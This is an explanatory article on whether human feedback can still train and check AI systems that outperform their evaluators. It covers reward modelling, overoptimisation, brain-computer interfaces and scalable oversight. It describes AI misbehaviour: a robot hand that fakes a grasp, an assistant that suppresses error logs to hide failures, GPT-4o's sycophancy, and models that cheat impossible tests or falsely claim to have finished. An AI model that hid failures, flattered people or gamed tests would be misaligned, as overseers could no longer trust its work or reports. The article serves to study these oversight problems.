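# Whether human feedback remains useful for training superhuman AI systems

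## Human feedback, superhuman systems and brain-computer interfaces

Human feedback in AI training consists of people's judgements of a system's work, given as ratings, choices between two answers, or corrections. Developers use these judgements to train or check the system. This depends on people who can tell good work from bad, and it is unclear how useful feedback remains once a system does the task better than anyone available to judge it.

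Suppose a mathematician has an afternoon to compare two attempted proofs of the same open conjecture, each forty pages long and written by an AI system. One is sound, but the other has a gap on page 31 that would take her months to find, if she could find it at all. Whichever proof she picks goes into the training data as the better one. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, similarly use a proof attempt as an example of work whose correctness a person may care about but lack the competence to determine.

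### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known way to train on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a numerical reward, and its parameters shift to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a rule that scores how helpful an answer is or how elegant a proof is, so RLHF gets the reward from people.

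*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train AI systems from human comparisons, tested on Atari games and simulated robots. As the system acts, software selects pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a contractor picks the better clip in each pair. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to score clips in a way that predicts those choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the system to behave in ways the reward model scores highly, which produces new clips to compare. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average and judged less than 1% of what the system did. Each experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

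Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI applied the method to language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors as evaluators, who wrote example answers that the researchers used to train GPT-3 to answer questions. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 more prompts, and only the reward model scored its answers. Evaluators preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

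All this depends on people finding it easier to recognise good work than to produce it. Few people could specify the joint movements of a backflip, but nearly anyone can recognise one. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (latest edition September 2026), likewise says that preference data has succeeded because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This may no longer be true for the mathematician with her two proofs.

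RLHF is now only one part of a language model's training after pretraining. Lambert describes the other two as imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer, supplies the score. Developers can do without an evaluator where such a check exists. The question about superhuman systems therefore concerns tasks that available checks cover only partly or not at all.

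### The Bradley–Terry formula

To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give answer A the score *a* and answer B the score *b*. The probability that an evaluator prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

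Training uses the formula to infer scores from evaluators' choices. The reward model starts with arbitrary scores and receives a penalty of −log P for each choice in the data, where P is the probability it gave to that choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the evaluator chose A and 1.31 when she chose B. Adjusting the scores to lower the total penalty makes the gaps between them match the observed frequencies. If evaluators prefer A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the gap settles near 1.

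The formula makes assumptions about evaluators, some of which are false even for easy work. It assumes consistent preferences, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that real preferences form cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons. Using a single score also assumes a single standard, but Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collect agreement rates of only 63% to 77% from three language-model projects, between evaluators or between evaluators and researchers. The formula also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in scores grows. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this of their contractors, so they assumed a 10% chance of a random answer.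 With their correction, the predicted chance of choosing the higher-scored option is 91% instead of 95% at a gap of 3, and never exceeds 95%.

None of these faults is specific to superhuman work. The more important problem for the mathematician is that the score measures how likely people are to prefer an answer, and the formula has no term for the actual quality of the proofs. Casper and colleagues make this point about RLHF in general: the reward model learns from approval, and a system can exploit any difference between what is good and what people rate as good.

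Suppose the sound proof deserves a score 3 points higher than the flawed one. Evaluators who can check both proofs would choose the sound one 95% of the time, and the reward model would learn the correct gap. If evaluators guessed instead, they would choose it half the time, and the reward model would learn a gap of zero. If the flawed proof won 73% of comparisons because it read more smoothly, the reward model would learn a gap of −1, and training would favour the flawed proof.

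Guessing is a milder failure than being swayed by smooth prose. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), a paper on careless evaluators, adds to the formula a number for the evaluator's commitment, where 1 restores the ideal version and 0 gives random labels. If that number multiplies the gap, an evaluator with a commitment of 0.5 facing a true gap of 3 behaves as though it were 1.5 and picks the better answer 82% of the time. The better answer still wins more often, so more labels will reveal the correct order. But no value between 0 and 1 describes an evaluator whom smooth prose sways towards the flawed proof, and more labels from people like her only give a more precise estimate of the wrong gap.

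*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the related argument that, under certain modelling assumptions, a systematic bias among distressed evaluators can survive averaging over many people and reach the trained system. The paper's parameter values are illustrative and still need to be measured, but the basic argument applies to any error that evaluators share, whether or not distress causes it.

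The last stage of training can then enlarge the error. In the standard objective, which Raheja and Pochhi set out, the system maximises its score minus a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, for drifting from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If the reward model overrates a flawed answer by one point and β is 0.5, the odds of that answer against an accurately scored one are e² (about 7.4) times what they should be.

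Lang and Forré offer a precise way to describe the mathematician's mistake. In their model, a piece of work has features, such as correctness and clarity, and a person gives each feature a weight according to how much she cares about it. The true value of the work is the weighted sum of its features. Her rating uses the same weights, but applies them to the features she *believes* the work has. Say she gives correctness a weight of 10 and clarity a weight of 2. A clear but wrong proof is worth 2 to her. If she thinks it is almost certainly correct, and puts correctness at 0.9, she rates it 11. Her rating is useless because her belief about the proof is wrong, even though nothing is wrong with her values.

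### Outcome feedback and process feedback

The mathematician could give outcome feedback, which is a judgement of the finished work, or process feedback, which is a judgement of the steps or reasoning that led to it.

Lambert describes outcome and process reward models for mathematical problems. An outcome reward model learns from labels that record only whether the final answer was right, so a solution that reaches the right number through two cancelling mistakes is labelled correct. A process reward model learns from a label at the end of each step: correct, neutral or incorrect. Step labels locate the mistake, but whoever supplies them must be able to follow every step. Developers can sometimes avoid this requirement by having the system finish the problem many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. This method only works when the right answer is already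 known, which rules out open conjectures.

The written steps of a proof are part of the finished work, so process feedback on them is ordinary refereeing. Some of the computation that produced those steps may appear in the system's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. The rest consists of numerical operations inside the network. To give feedback on that computation, a person would have to understand it, which is much more demanding than refereeing the proof.

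### What "superhuman" means

A system is superhuman at a task if it does that task better than the best available human evaluators. Being superhuman at one task doesn't imply being superhuman at others. Chess programs, for example, have beaten the strongest human players for decades but can do nothing else. Superhuman work can also be easy to judge, since anyone who knows the rules of chess can see who won.

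Language models' abilities have been uneven from early on. The 2022 model of Ouyang and colleagues could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though its feedback data contained very few examples of either. Yet it made up facts and failed to notice false premises in its instructions. Performance can also be uneven within a single task. Casper and colleagues cite work in which systems with "superhuman" skill fail catastrophically against opponents designed to exploit them. An evaluator may therefore face a system that is far better than she is in one part of its output and worse in the next, with no sign of where the change comes.

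A system can exceed its evaluator in speed and volume, breadth of knowledge, or depth of insight, and the evaluator's options for responding depend on the kind of advantage.

If a system exceeds her only in speed and volume, she can check any single piece of its work but not all of it. When it writes ten thousand routine lemmas overnight, she can check a sample, or train a reward model on the sample and let it score the rest, as Christiano and colleagues did with their 1%. A system with greater breadth draws on more fields than one person knows. If a proof combines number theory with the theory of fluid flow, a panel of specialists might cover it between them, at some expense and with some risk of missing an error where the fields meet. If a system exceeds humans in depth, no person or panel could see why its work is right or wrong in any practicable amount of time. Most of the disagreement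 about human feedback is about whether anything other than more time and more people can close that gap.

Research into how limited evaluators could supervise systems that outperform them is called scalable oversight. The term's meaning has shifted a little. Casper and colleagues, following a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, define it as the ability to supervise models effectively with limited resources and bandwidth. That definition best fits a shortage of time, as in the example of the ten thousand lemmas. According to Casper and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Samuel Bowman and colleagues was about a shortage of ability. Bowman's team devised tasks on which non-experts struggle to grade answers accurately, and argued that human feedback alone will not be enough for superhuman systems. Lang and Forré use the term in this later sense.

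### Brain-computer interfaces

If human evaluators are too slow or see too little, one proposal is to augment them with brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). A BCI records brain activity for a computer to use, stimulates the brain, or does both. Recording is often called "reading" and stimulation "writing".

Sensors outside the skull can read only the blurred activity of many neurons, so surgeons have to put electrodes into the brain to record single neurons. In April 2021 Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-computer interface company, showed a macaque playing the video game Pong through an implant with 1,024 electrodes. According to *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), an essay on the MIT computing college's website, devices that use AI to decode brain signals have since let patients go from spelling letter by letter to producing conversational text and natural-sounding speech. The essay's example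 of a device that sends signals into the brain is adaptive deep brain stimulation for movement disorders, in which an algorithm reads markers in the brain and adjusts the stimulation. These medical uses are very different from judging a proof.

The philosopher Robert Long described three possible uses of brain-computer interfaces in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (2021). *Enhancement* would make people more capable, for example by adding senses or augmenting thought. *Merging* would join a person and an AI system into something like a single agent. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have advocated merging, and it is Neuralink's stated purpose. *Alignment aid* would use brain recordings as extra data about how people think and what they value, to help make AI systems pursue what people want. Long thought alignment aid would only require reading from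 the brain, whereas enhancement and merging would also require writing to it.

Alignment aid is the use closest to RLHF. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a workshop that listed six ways neurotechnology might help with alignment, including a BCI that creates a reward signal. If the mathematician felt a brief doubt at page 31, such a device might detect it, whereas her choice between the two proofs would not record it. The device could not detect a doubt she never had. Enhancement and merging are more ambitious because they might let her find the gap.

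*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), by the pseudonymous writer niplav, examines what happens to such a partnership when the AI system becomes superhuman. While the system is weaker than the person, it limits what the pair can do. Once it passes human ability in most of the areas a task requires, the person becomes the limit. If the system drafts a proof in one minute and the person needs four hours to judge it, making the system ten times faster saves only 54 seconds. Such a pair might lose out to AI systems with no human part, and whoever runs it would have a reason to remove the person.

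niplav names two sources of the bottleneck: the difference in speed of thought, and increasingly alien abstractions in the system that somebody would have to translate into human concepts. The same essay also contains a more hopeful suggestion, that a person connected to an AI system might follow its thinking in real time and catch undesirable reasoning as it happened. niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, and the essay reports no experiments, so both points are conjectures about devices that do not exist. They do mark out two separate things that a BCI would have to achieve.

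### The performance problem and the transparency problem

The *performance problem* is that people may be unable to tell good work from bad when the system is better at the task than they are. If a mathematician can't tell which of two proofs is sound, for example, her feedback will be uninformative or misleading about their quality, and a system trained on it may get better at producing proofs that look right, whether or not they are.

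The *transparency problem* is that people may be unable to follow or check the internal reasoning that produced a system's work. Even a person who knew that a proof was sound might have no idea how the system found it, what else it considered, or whether the same process would work as well on the next task. The problem is more acute with a brain-computer interface, because a direct connection to the system's internal states would help a person only if they could understand those states.

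Either problem can occur without the other. If the sound proof were in a formal language, a small program could verify each line, and she could trust the result without understanding how the system found it. With a plan for a national pension scheme, for example, an evaluator might follow every step of the reasoning and still be unable to tell whether the plan is good, because that depends on what people do over forty years.

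## The case that feedback fails when the system outperforms its judges

The pessimistic answer to the performance problem is that human feedback becomes harmful once a system outperforms its evaluators, because training on it teaches the system to exploit their mistakes. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training on human feedback makes a system more likely to produce whatever its evaluators approve of.
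2. Approval departs from quality wherever evaluators make systematic mistakes, and they make more of these when the work is beyond their own ability.
3. Strong enough training leads the system to work that wins approval through those mistakes.
4. A more capable system reaches more of this work than a weaker one does.
5. Therefore, as systems outgrow their evaluators, training on human feedback increasingly raises approval without raising quality, and can even lower quality.

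RLHF rewards approval by design, but the other three premises are empirical. People certainly make systematic mistakes. Only experiments can show how often they make them on difficult work, and how much training it takes before a system exploits those mistakes. There is least evidence for the claim that more capable systems exploit more of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a version of this argument in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable" errors. A learning system can pick up these errors just as it picks up genuine preferences. Yudkowsky thinks people might solve the problems on his list with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects that they will have to succeed "on the first critical try".

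In 2023 OpenAI announced a research effort on "superalignment", the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. The company wrote that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", and that RLHF relies on such supervision. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner compares humans evaluating these future systems to first graders supervising people with several doctorates. He says RLHF works very well on current systems, so his pessimism is about later ones.

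### Rising approval with no rise in quality

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. An evaluator approves 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so 72 correct answers and 4 wrong ones pass. Of the 76 approved answers, about 95% are correct.

Now suppose further training leaves the number of correct answers at 80 but makes the wrong ones more convincing, so that the evaluator approves 60% of them. It then approves 72 correct answers and 12 wrong ones. Total approvals rise from 76 to 84, while the share of approved answers that are correct falls from about 95% to 86%.

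The developer sees only the approvals, which suggest that the system has improved. If the evaluator's error rates had stayed the same, a system with about 91 correct answers would also have received 84 approvals, so the developer can't tell from the approval rate whether the improvement is real. If training continued until the evaluator approved 90% of wrong answers, the same rate as for correct ones, her approval would carry no information about correctness. If she approved wrong answers at an even higher rate, an approved answer would be less likely to be correct than one picked at random.

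In practice, training often improves the work as well as its appearance. Suppose it raises the number of correct answers to 90 out of 100 but also leads the evaluator to approve 60% of the wrong ones. If she approves 90% of the correct ones, she approves 87 answers in total, of which 93% are correct, and the user is better off overall. The outcome depends on whether training improves the work faster than it makes bad work look better. Pessimists expect appearance to improve faster because an evaluator cannot reward correctness she cannot detect.

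### Random errors and systematic errors

RLHF has worked even though evaluators have always been unreliable, and one possible explanation is that their errors cancel out. Averaging does cancel random errors, but it doesn't remove the errors that evaluators share. If each evaluator is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 101 evaluators is right about 98% of the time.

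*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that training can tolerate many random errors in its labels. A 70-billion-parameter reward model took the place of human evaluators and compared up to 300,000 pairs of answers. When random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, smaller reward models trained on them still produced gains that grew with the amount of data, in roughly the same pattern as without noise.

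The noise followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so it mostly reversed choices between answers of similar quality and rarely those where one answer was clearly better. An evaluator who cannot see the gap on page 31 of a proof may get even a clear case wrong, and so may every colleague with the same training. The experiment therefore resolves the concern about careless evaluators, but not the concern about evaluators who are less capable than the system they judge.

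### Over-optimising a reward model

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in RLHF. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its scores as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

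They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved the system, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the optimised system gives each answer the same probability as the original and grows as the two differ. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold score *R* fitted these formulas:

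Best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α measures the initial benefit of optimising, and β measures how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here for easy arithmetic, picking the best of about 150 answers gives a *d* of 2 and a peak gain of 1. Picking the best of about 22,000 gives a *d* of 3 and a gain of only 0.75, because the extra searching found answers with higher proxy scores but lower gold-model scores. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using *n* up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for *n* up to 60,000.

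Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall in quality to optimisation pushing answers outside the range on which the reward model was trained. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise alone doesn't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues considered a proxy score equal to true quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of quality on average, so quality never declines.

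These results support the premise that optimisation reaches the errors in what it optimises, but not the premise that more capable systems reach more of them. When Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both models. However, the comparison covered only two sizes, and neither model could have planned to manipulate a reward model. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas may break down for systems that can.

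The experiment also left out human error, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their setup could not capture a second gap, between what evaluators choose and what they want. The usual remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the system's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculated that splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds adds βd log k to the gold score. But retraining only helps if the fresh labels are right, because evaluators who misjudge the new answers will teach the new reward model the same mistake.

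Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. A quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the pattern of quality rising and then falling.

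Aouad and colleagues calculated how much a given amount of feedback can improve a system. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence from the original system of at most *K*, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*. Increasing the divergence beyond log *M* therefore brings little benefit and risks over-optimisation. More data also has sharply diminishing returns, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log *M* by only about 40%. Their experiments fitted this pattern closely, though they have yet to test it with human preferences.

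### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. As Gao and colleagues recall, the hand learned only to appear to grasp it. It moved between the camera and the ball, and from that angle the evaluators could not tell the difference. A second camera would have exposed the trick, because the evaluators could recognise a successful grasp when they had a clear view.

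*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses such failures mathematically. In its model, an evaluator sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and rates the work by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats her ratings as though she had seen everything, so with unlimited feedback it produces a system that maximises how good the work looks to her on average.

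Apparent value can be higher or lower than true value, so Lang and colleagues measure the two errors separately. Overestimation is the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, and counts as zero when it doesn't. Underestimation is the amount by which apparent value falls short, and likewise never goes below zero. They then define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparison with the system that would truly be best:

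- *Deceptive inflation*: average overestimation is higher, and so is apparent value.
- *Overjustification*: average underestimation is lower, but so is true value.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" illustrates deceptive inflation with an AI assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure.

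Suppose, using invented values, that a successful installation is worth 10, an untouched system 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, and that the installation works half the time. Installing openly is worth 2.5 on average, and installing with errors suppressed is worth 2. But when a suppressed installation fails, the evaluator sees only an empty log. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the system is untouched, she values the outcome at −0.6 instead of −6. Suppressing errors then looks better to her than installing openly, at 4.7 on average against 2.5, so RLHF teaches the assistant to hide its failures. To remove this incentive, she would have to put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

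Too much suspicion from the evaluator leads to overjustification. In another example, a successful installation shows no message by default, but the assistant can produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. If she tends to assume that no message means the assistant did nothing, RLHF trains the assistant to produce the log anyway. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire hour-long meeting with an adviser proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

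Their main theorem covers cases in which what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. In these cases, a system that is best by apparent value but not by true value must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a system that is best by true value but not by apparent value. On average, apparent value minus true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. This difference is larger for the system that looks best, because its apparent value is higher and its true value is lower. That system must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

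The theorem doesn't give the size of the damage or how often it will occur, and a limited view doesn't always cause it. Lang and colleagues note that if an evaluator knew exactly how the system tends to behave and reasoned perfectly about it, apparent and true value would be equal on average. The damage comes from an evaluator's false expectations about what she can't see. If developers knew those expectations, they could correct for them, and this correction produced the best behaviour in three of four small simulations. In the fourth, several sets of values would have led to the same feedback, so the correction could not identify the evaluator's actual values.

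A mathematician judging a proof from a superhuman system has a similar problem. She can read every page but cannot tell whether the proof is sound, so her rating depends on what she believes about it, as in Lang and Forré's model.

### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025 OpenAI trained a ChatGPT model partly on its users' approval and had to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users reported that it even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

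Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. By Sunday 27 April it could see that this was a mistake, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

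In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It named the thumbs-up data as one likely contributor. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up data from that of the other changes.

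The case supports the premise that people don't always approve of the better answer, and suggests that training can favour the answer they approve of. It is weaker evidence about superhuman systems, because flattery is easy to recognise. Expert testers partly noticed it before the release, and the public noticed it within days. So human feedback exposed the failure, although a different kind of human feedback had probably helped cause it. People might take longer to notice the flaws in a bad proof or pension scheme.

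### Honest error, learned flattery and deliberate deception

A superhuman system could hand the mathematician a flawed proof for three reasons. It might have missed the gap itself, which would be an *honest error*. Training might have favoured confident, fluent prose because evaluators like it, so the system presents the flawed step as confidently as every other step. That would be *learned flattery*, and it requires no awareness of the gap or of the mathematician. Or the system might have identified the gap and worded page 31 so that she would not look there, which would be *deliberate deception*.

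Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as tailoring responses to exploit quirks in human evaluators without improving the responses, which fits learned flattery. The robot hand is another example, since its behavior required no awareness of being watched. Lang and colleagues adopt a definition of deception that covers any systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the system intends it. "Deceptive inflation" can therefore describe learned flattery as well as deliberate deception.

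The argument from exploitable errors depends only on a system learning to flatter its judges. People who doubt that AI systems have intentions can still accept it, and evidence that a system has no hidden plan doesn't refute it.

The three causes call for different remedies. Ordinary feedback can reduce honest errors that evaluators recognise. Learned flattery requires a different kind of feedback, such as judgements made after the consequences are known. Deliberate deception is harder to train away, because penalising the deceptions that evaluators catch also rewards the ones they miss. The system's output might look the same in all three cases, so telling them apart may require evidence about its internal reasoning, which raises the transparency problem.

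*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The developers could catch the false claims because they knew that no solution existed, an advantage they would not have had with an open conjecture.

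### Hard-to-supervise tasks

OpenAI's superalignment team planned to have AI systems do a growing share of the research needed to keep later systems safe. The team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, disbanded in May 2024, according to *What is superalignment?*, but versions of the plan remain popular. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the plan could lead researchers to trust a dangerous system even if the AI systems doing the research have no hidden agenda.

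Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. People may still judge a fuzzy task reliably without such criteria. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, even if they can't define exactly what a bus is. Bowkis and colleagues worry about *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a test of a model's honesty shows about how the model will behave after release.

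If people give feedback on tasks that are hard to judge, training favours conclusions that convince them. Human researchers also make mistakes and want to persuade their colleagues, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. Training for approval removes errors that reviewers notice, so those that remain are mostly ones they miss. Some errors won't look like human ones. An AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Other errors may be in arguments that no person can follow. AI systems can also produce far more research than people have time to review.

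Errors may also be correlated, because many copies of the same model do the research. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all would be wrong if it were false, the chance is at least one in ten. A reviewer could find no fault in any single paper and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

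One objection is that later testing can correct experts' shared mistakes. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until later experiments exposed the error. Bowkis and colleagues agree that repeated testing often corrects bad judgement, but say that safety research lacks a safe way to do it. The first clear sign that researchers were wrong about a system might be the catastrophe they were trying to prevent. This is a good reply for irreversible decisions. It has much less force for work whose mistakes surface early and with little harm, as they did with GPT-4o, and biased feedback may still be good enough for such work.

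Bowkis and colleagues argue from examples and do not measure how often reviewers would miss such errors. They conclude that direct human feedback won't be sufficient for hard-to-supervise tasks, because approval on these tasks does not indicate correctness. They see two other options: training systems on related tasks that people can judge and relying on the ability to carry over, or scalable oversight, such as breaking a task into parts that are easier to judge. Existing oversight methods, including debate between AI systems, have no good way of combining correlated evidence, and some of the parts will still require judgement. Bowkis and colleagues think the approach would still help if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how far this is the case.

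## The case that people can still judge with AI assistance

The optimistic answer to the performance problem is that evaluators can use AI help. If an AI system can write a forty-page proof, another copy of it can help a mathematician look for gaps. She would need to recognise a flaw once the copy had pointed it out, but she wouldn't need to match the system's ability. This argument depends on the claim that checking work is often easier than producing it.

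### Where checking is easier than producing

The claim clearly holds for sudoku. Solving a hard puzzle can take an hour of trial and error, but anyone can check a finished grid by comparing it with the printed clues and looking for repeated digits in any row, column or box. The checker doesn't need to be good at solving sudoku, and she can detect any wrong grid because those checks cover everything that makes a solution correct.

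Computer scientists study the same contrast. P is the class of problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe NP contains problems outside P, though nobody has proved it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares P to tasks people can demonstrate themselves, and NP to tasks people can judge but not perform, such as the robot's backflip.

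The claim holds less firmly for proofs. A reader doesn't have to rediscover the argument, but mathematicians leave out steps they consider routine, and filling them in can take months. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on using AI systems to do alignment research, thinks people have still been decent at judging whether mathematics is correct, even without formal proof checkers.

The claim fails for much of a long-range plan. An evaluator can check the pension plan's arithmetic and sources today, but not whether birth rates, wages and the actions of future governments will match its assumptions.

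Conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, is also difficult because people mostly have to evaluate an argument by thinking about it. Carlsmith contrasts this with work that people can evaluate by a number, such as a model's prediction error, and with what he calls normal science, where experiments and mathematics settle many disputes. He considers humanity's record of reaching agreement much weaker in conceptual research than in these other fields. To notice that an argument overlooks something important, a reader may have to think of the missing consideration herself, which can be as hard as writing the argument.

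Checking work is therefore easier than producing it when the work contains steps that a person can check one at a time, or when someone can expand it into such steps. Researchers have proposed several ways for AI systems to expand work like this.

### Critiques and AI helpers

The simplest kind of help is a written critique. One model produces an answer, and the same model or another one lists possible flaws, which the evaluator checks before rating the answer. William Saunders and colleagues worked on self-critique in 2022. Suppose a mathematician is evaluating a forty-page proof, and a critique says that an inequality on page 31 fails for even numbers. She can test the inequality with an even number herself, without having to search all forty pages or trust the critic.

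She learns much less if the critic reports no flaw, because the proof may be sound, or the critic may have missed a gap or failed to mention it. A critique can also be wrong in a way she can't detect. Irving and colleagues point out that an alleged flaw may have flaws of its own, which somebody would then have to show her.

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains AI systems in stages to help people evaluate harder tasks. Developers first use ordinary human feedback to train systems on tasks that people can judge unaided. Those systems then help people evaluate a harder task, and a reward model learns from the assisted judgements. The system trained on that reward model can then help people evaluate an even harder one. For the pension plan, one helper might check the arithmetic, another might summarise the evidence on birth rates, and a third might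 look for conflicts with existing law. The evaluator would combine their findings into a rating. The method works only if people can judge each helper's task well enough to train it, and a mistake that a helper learns early could affect every later stage.

Iterated amplification, proposed by Paul Christiano and colleagues in the same year, uses AI assistance to produce answers as well as to judge them. As Irving and colleagues summarise it, a person splits a question she can't answer into subquestions, the AI system answers those, and she combines the results. Developers then train the system to give the combined answer directly, so that it can handle harder subquestions in the next round. If every question splits into ten, six levels of splitting produce a million small questions, far more than she could work through herself, so developers also train models to imitate how she splits questions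 and combines answers.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, group the two 2018 proposals together because both break a hard evaluation into simpler problems that people can supervise and recombine. Both therefore depend on someone finding a good way to break up the evaluation. Irving and colleagues see an apparent advantage in debate, which can work even when no person could find the right subquestions.

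### Debate

In debate, two AI systems compete to convince a human judge. The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The two debating systems are allowed to give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. After training, developers can use a system's answers without running the debate. A reward model can also learn to predict the judge's decisions and replace her in most training debates.

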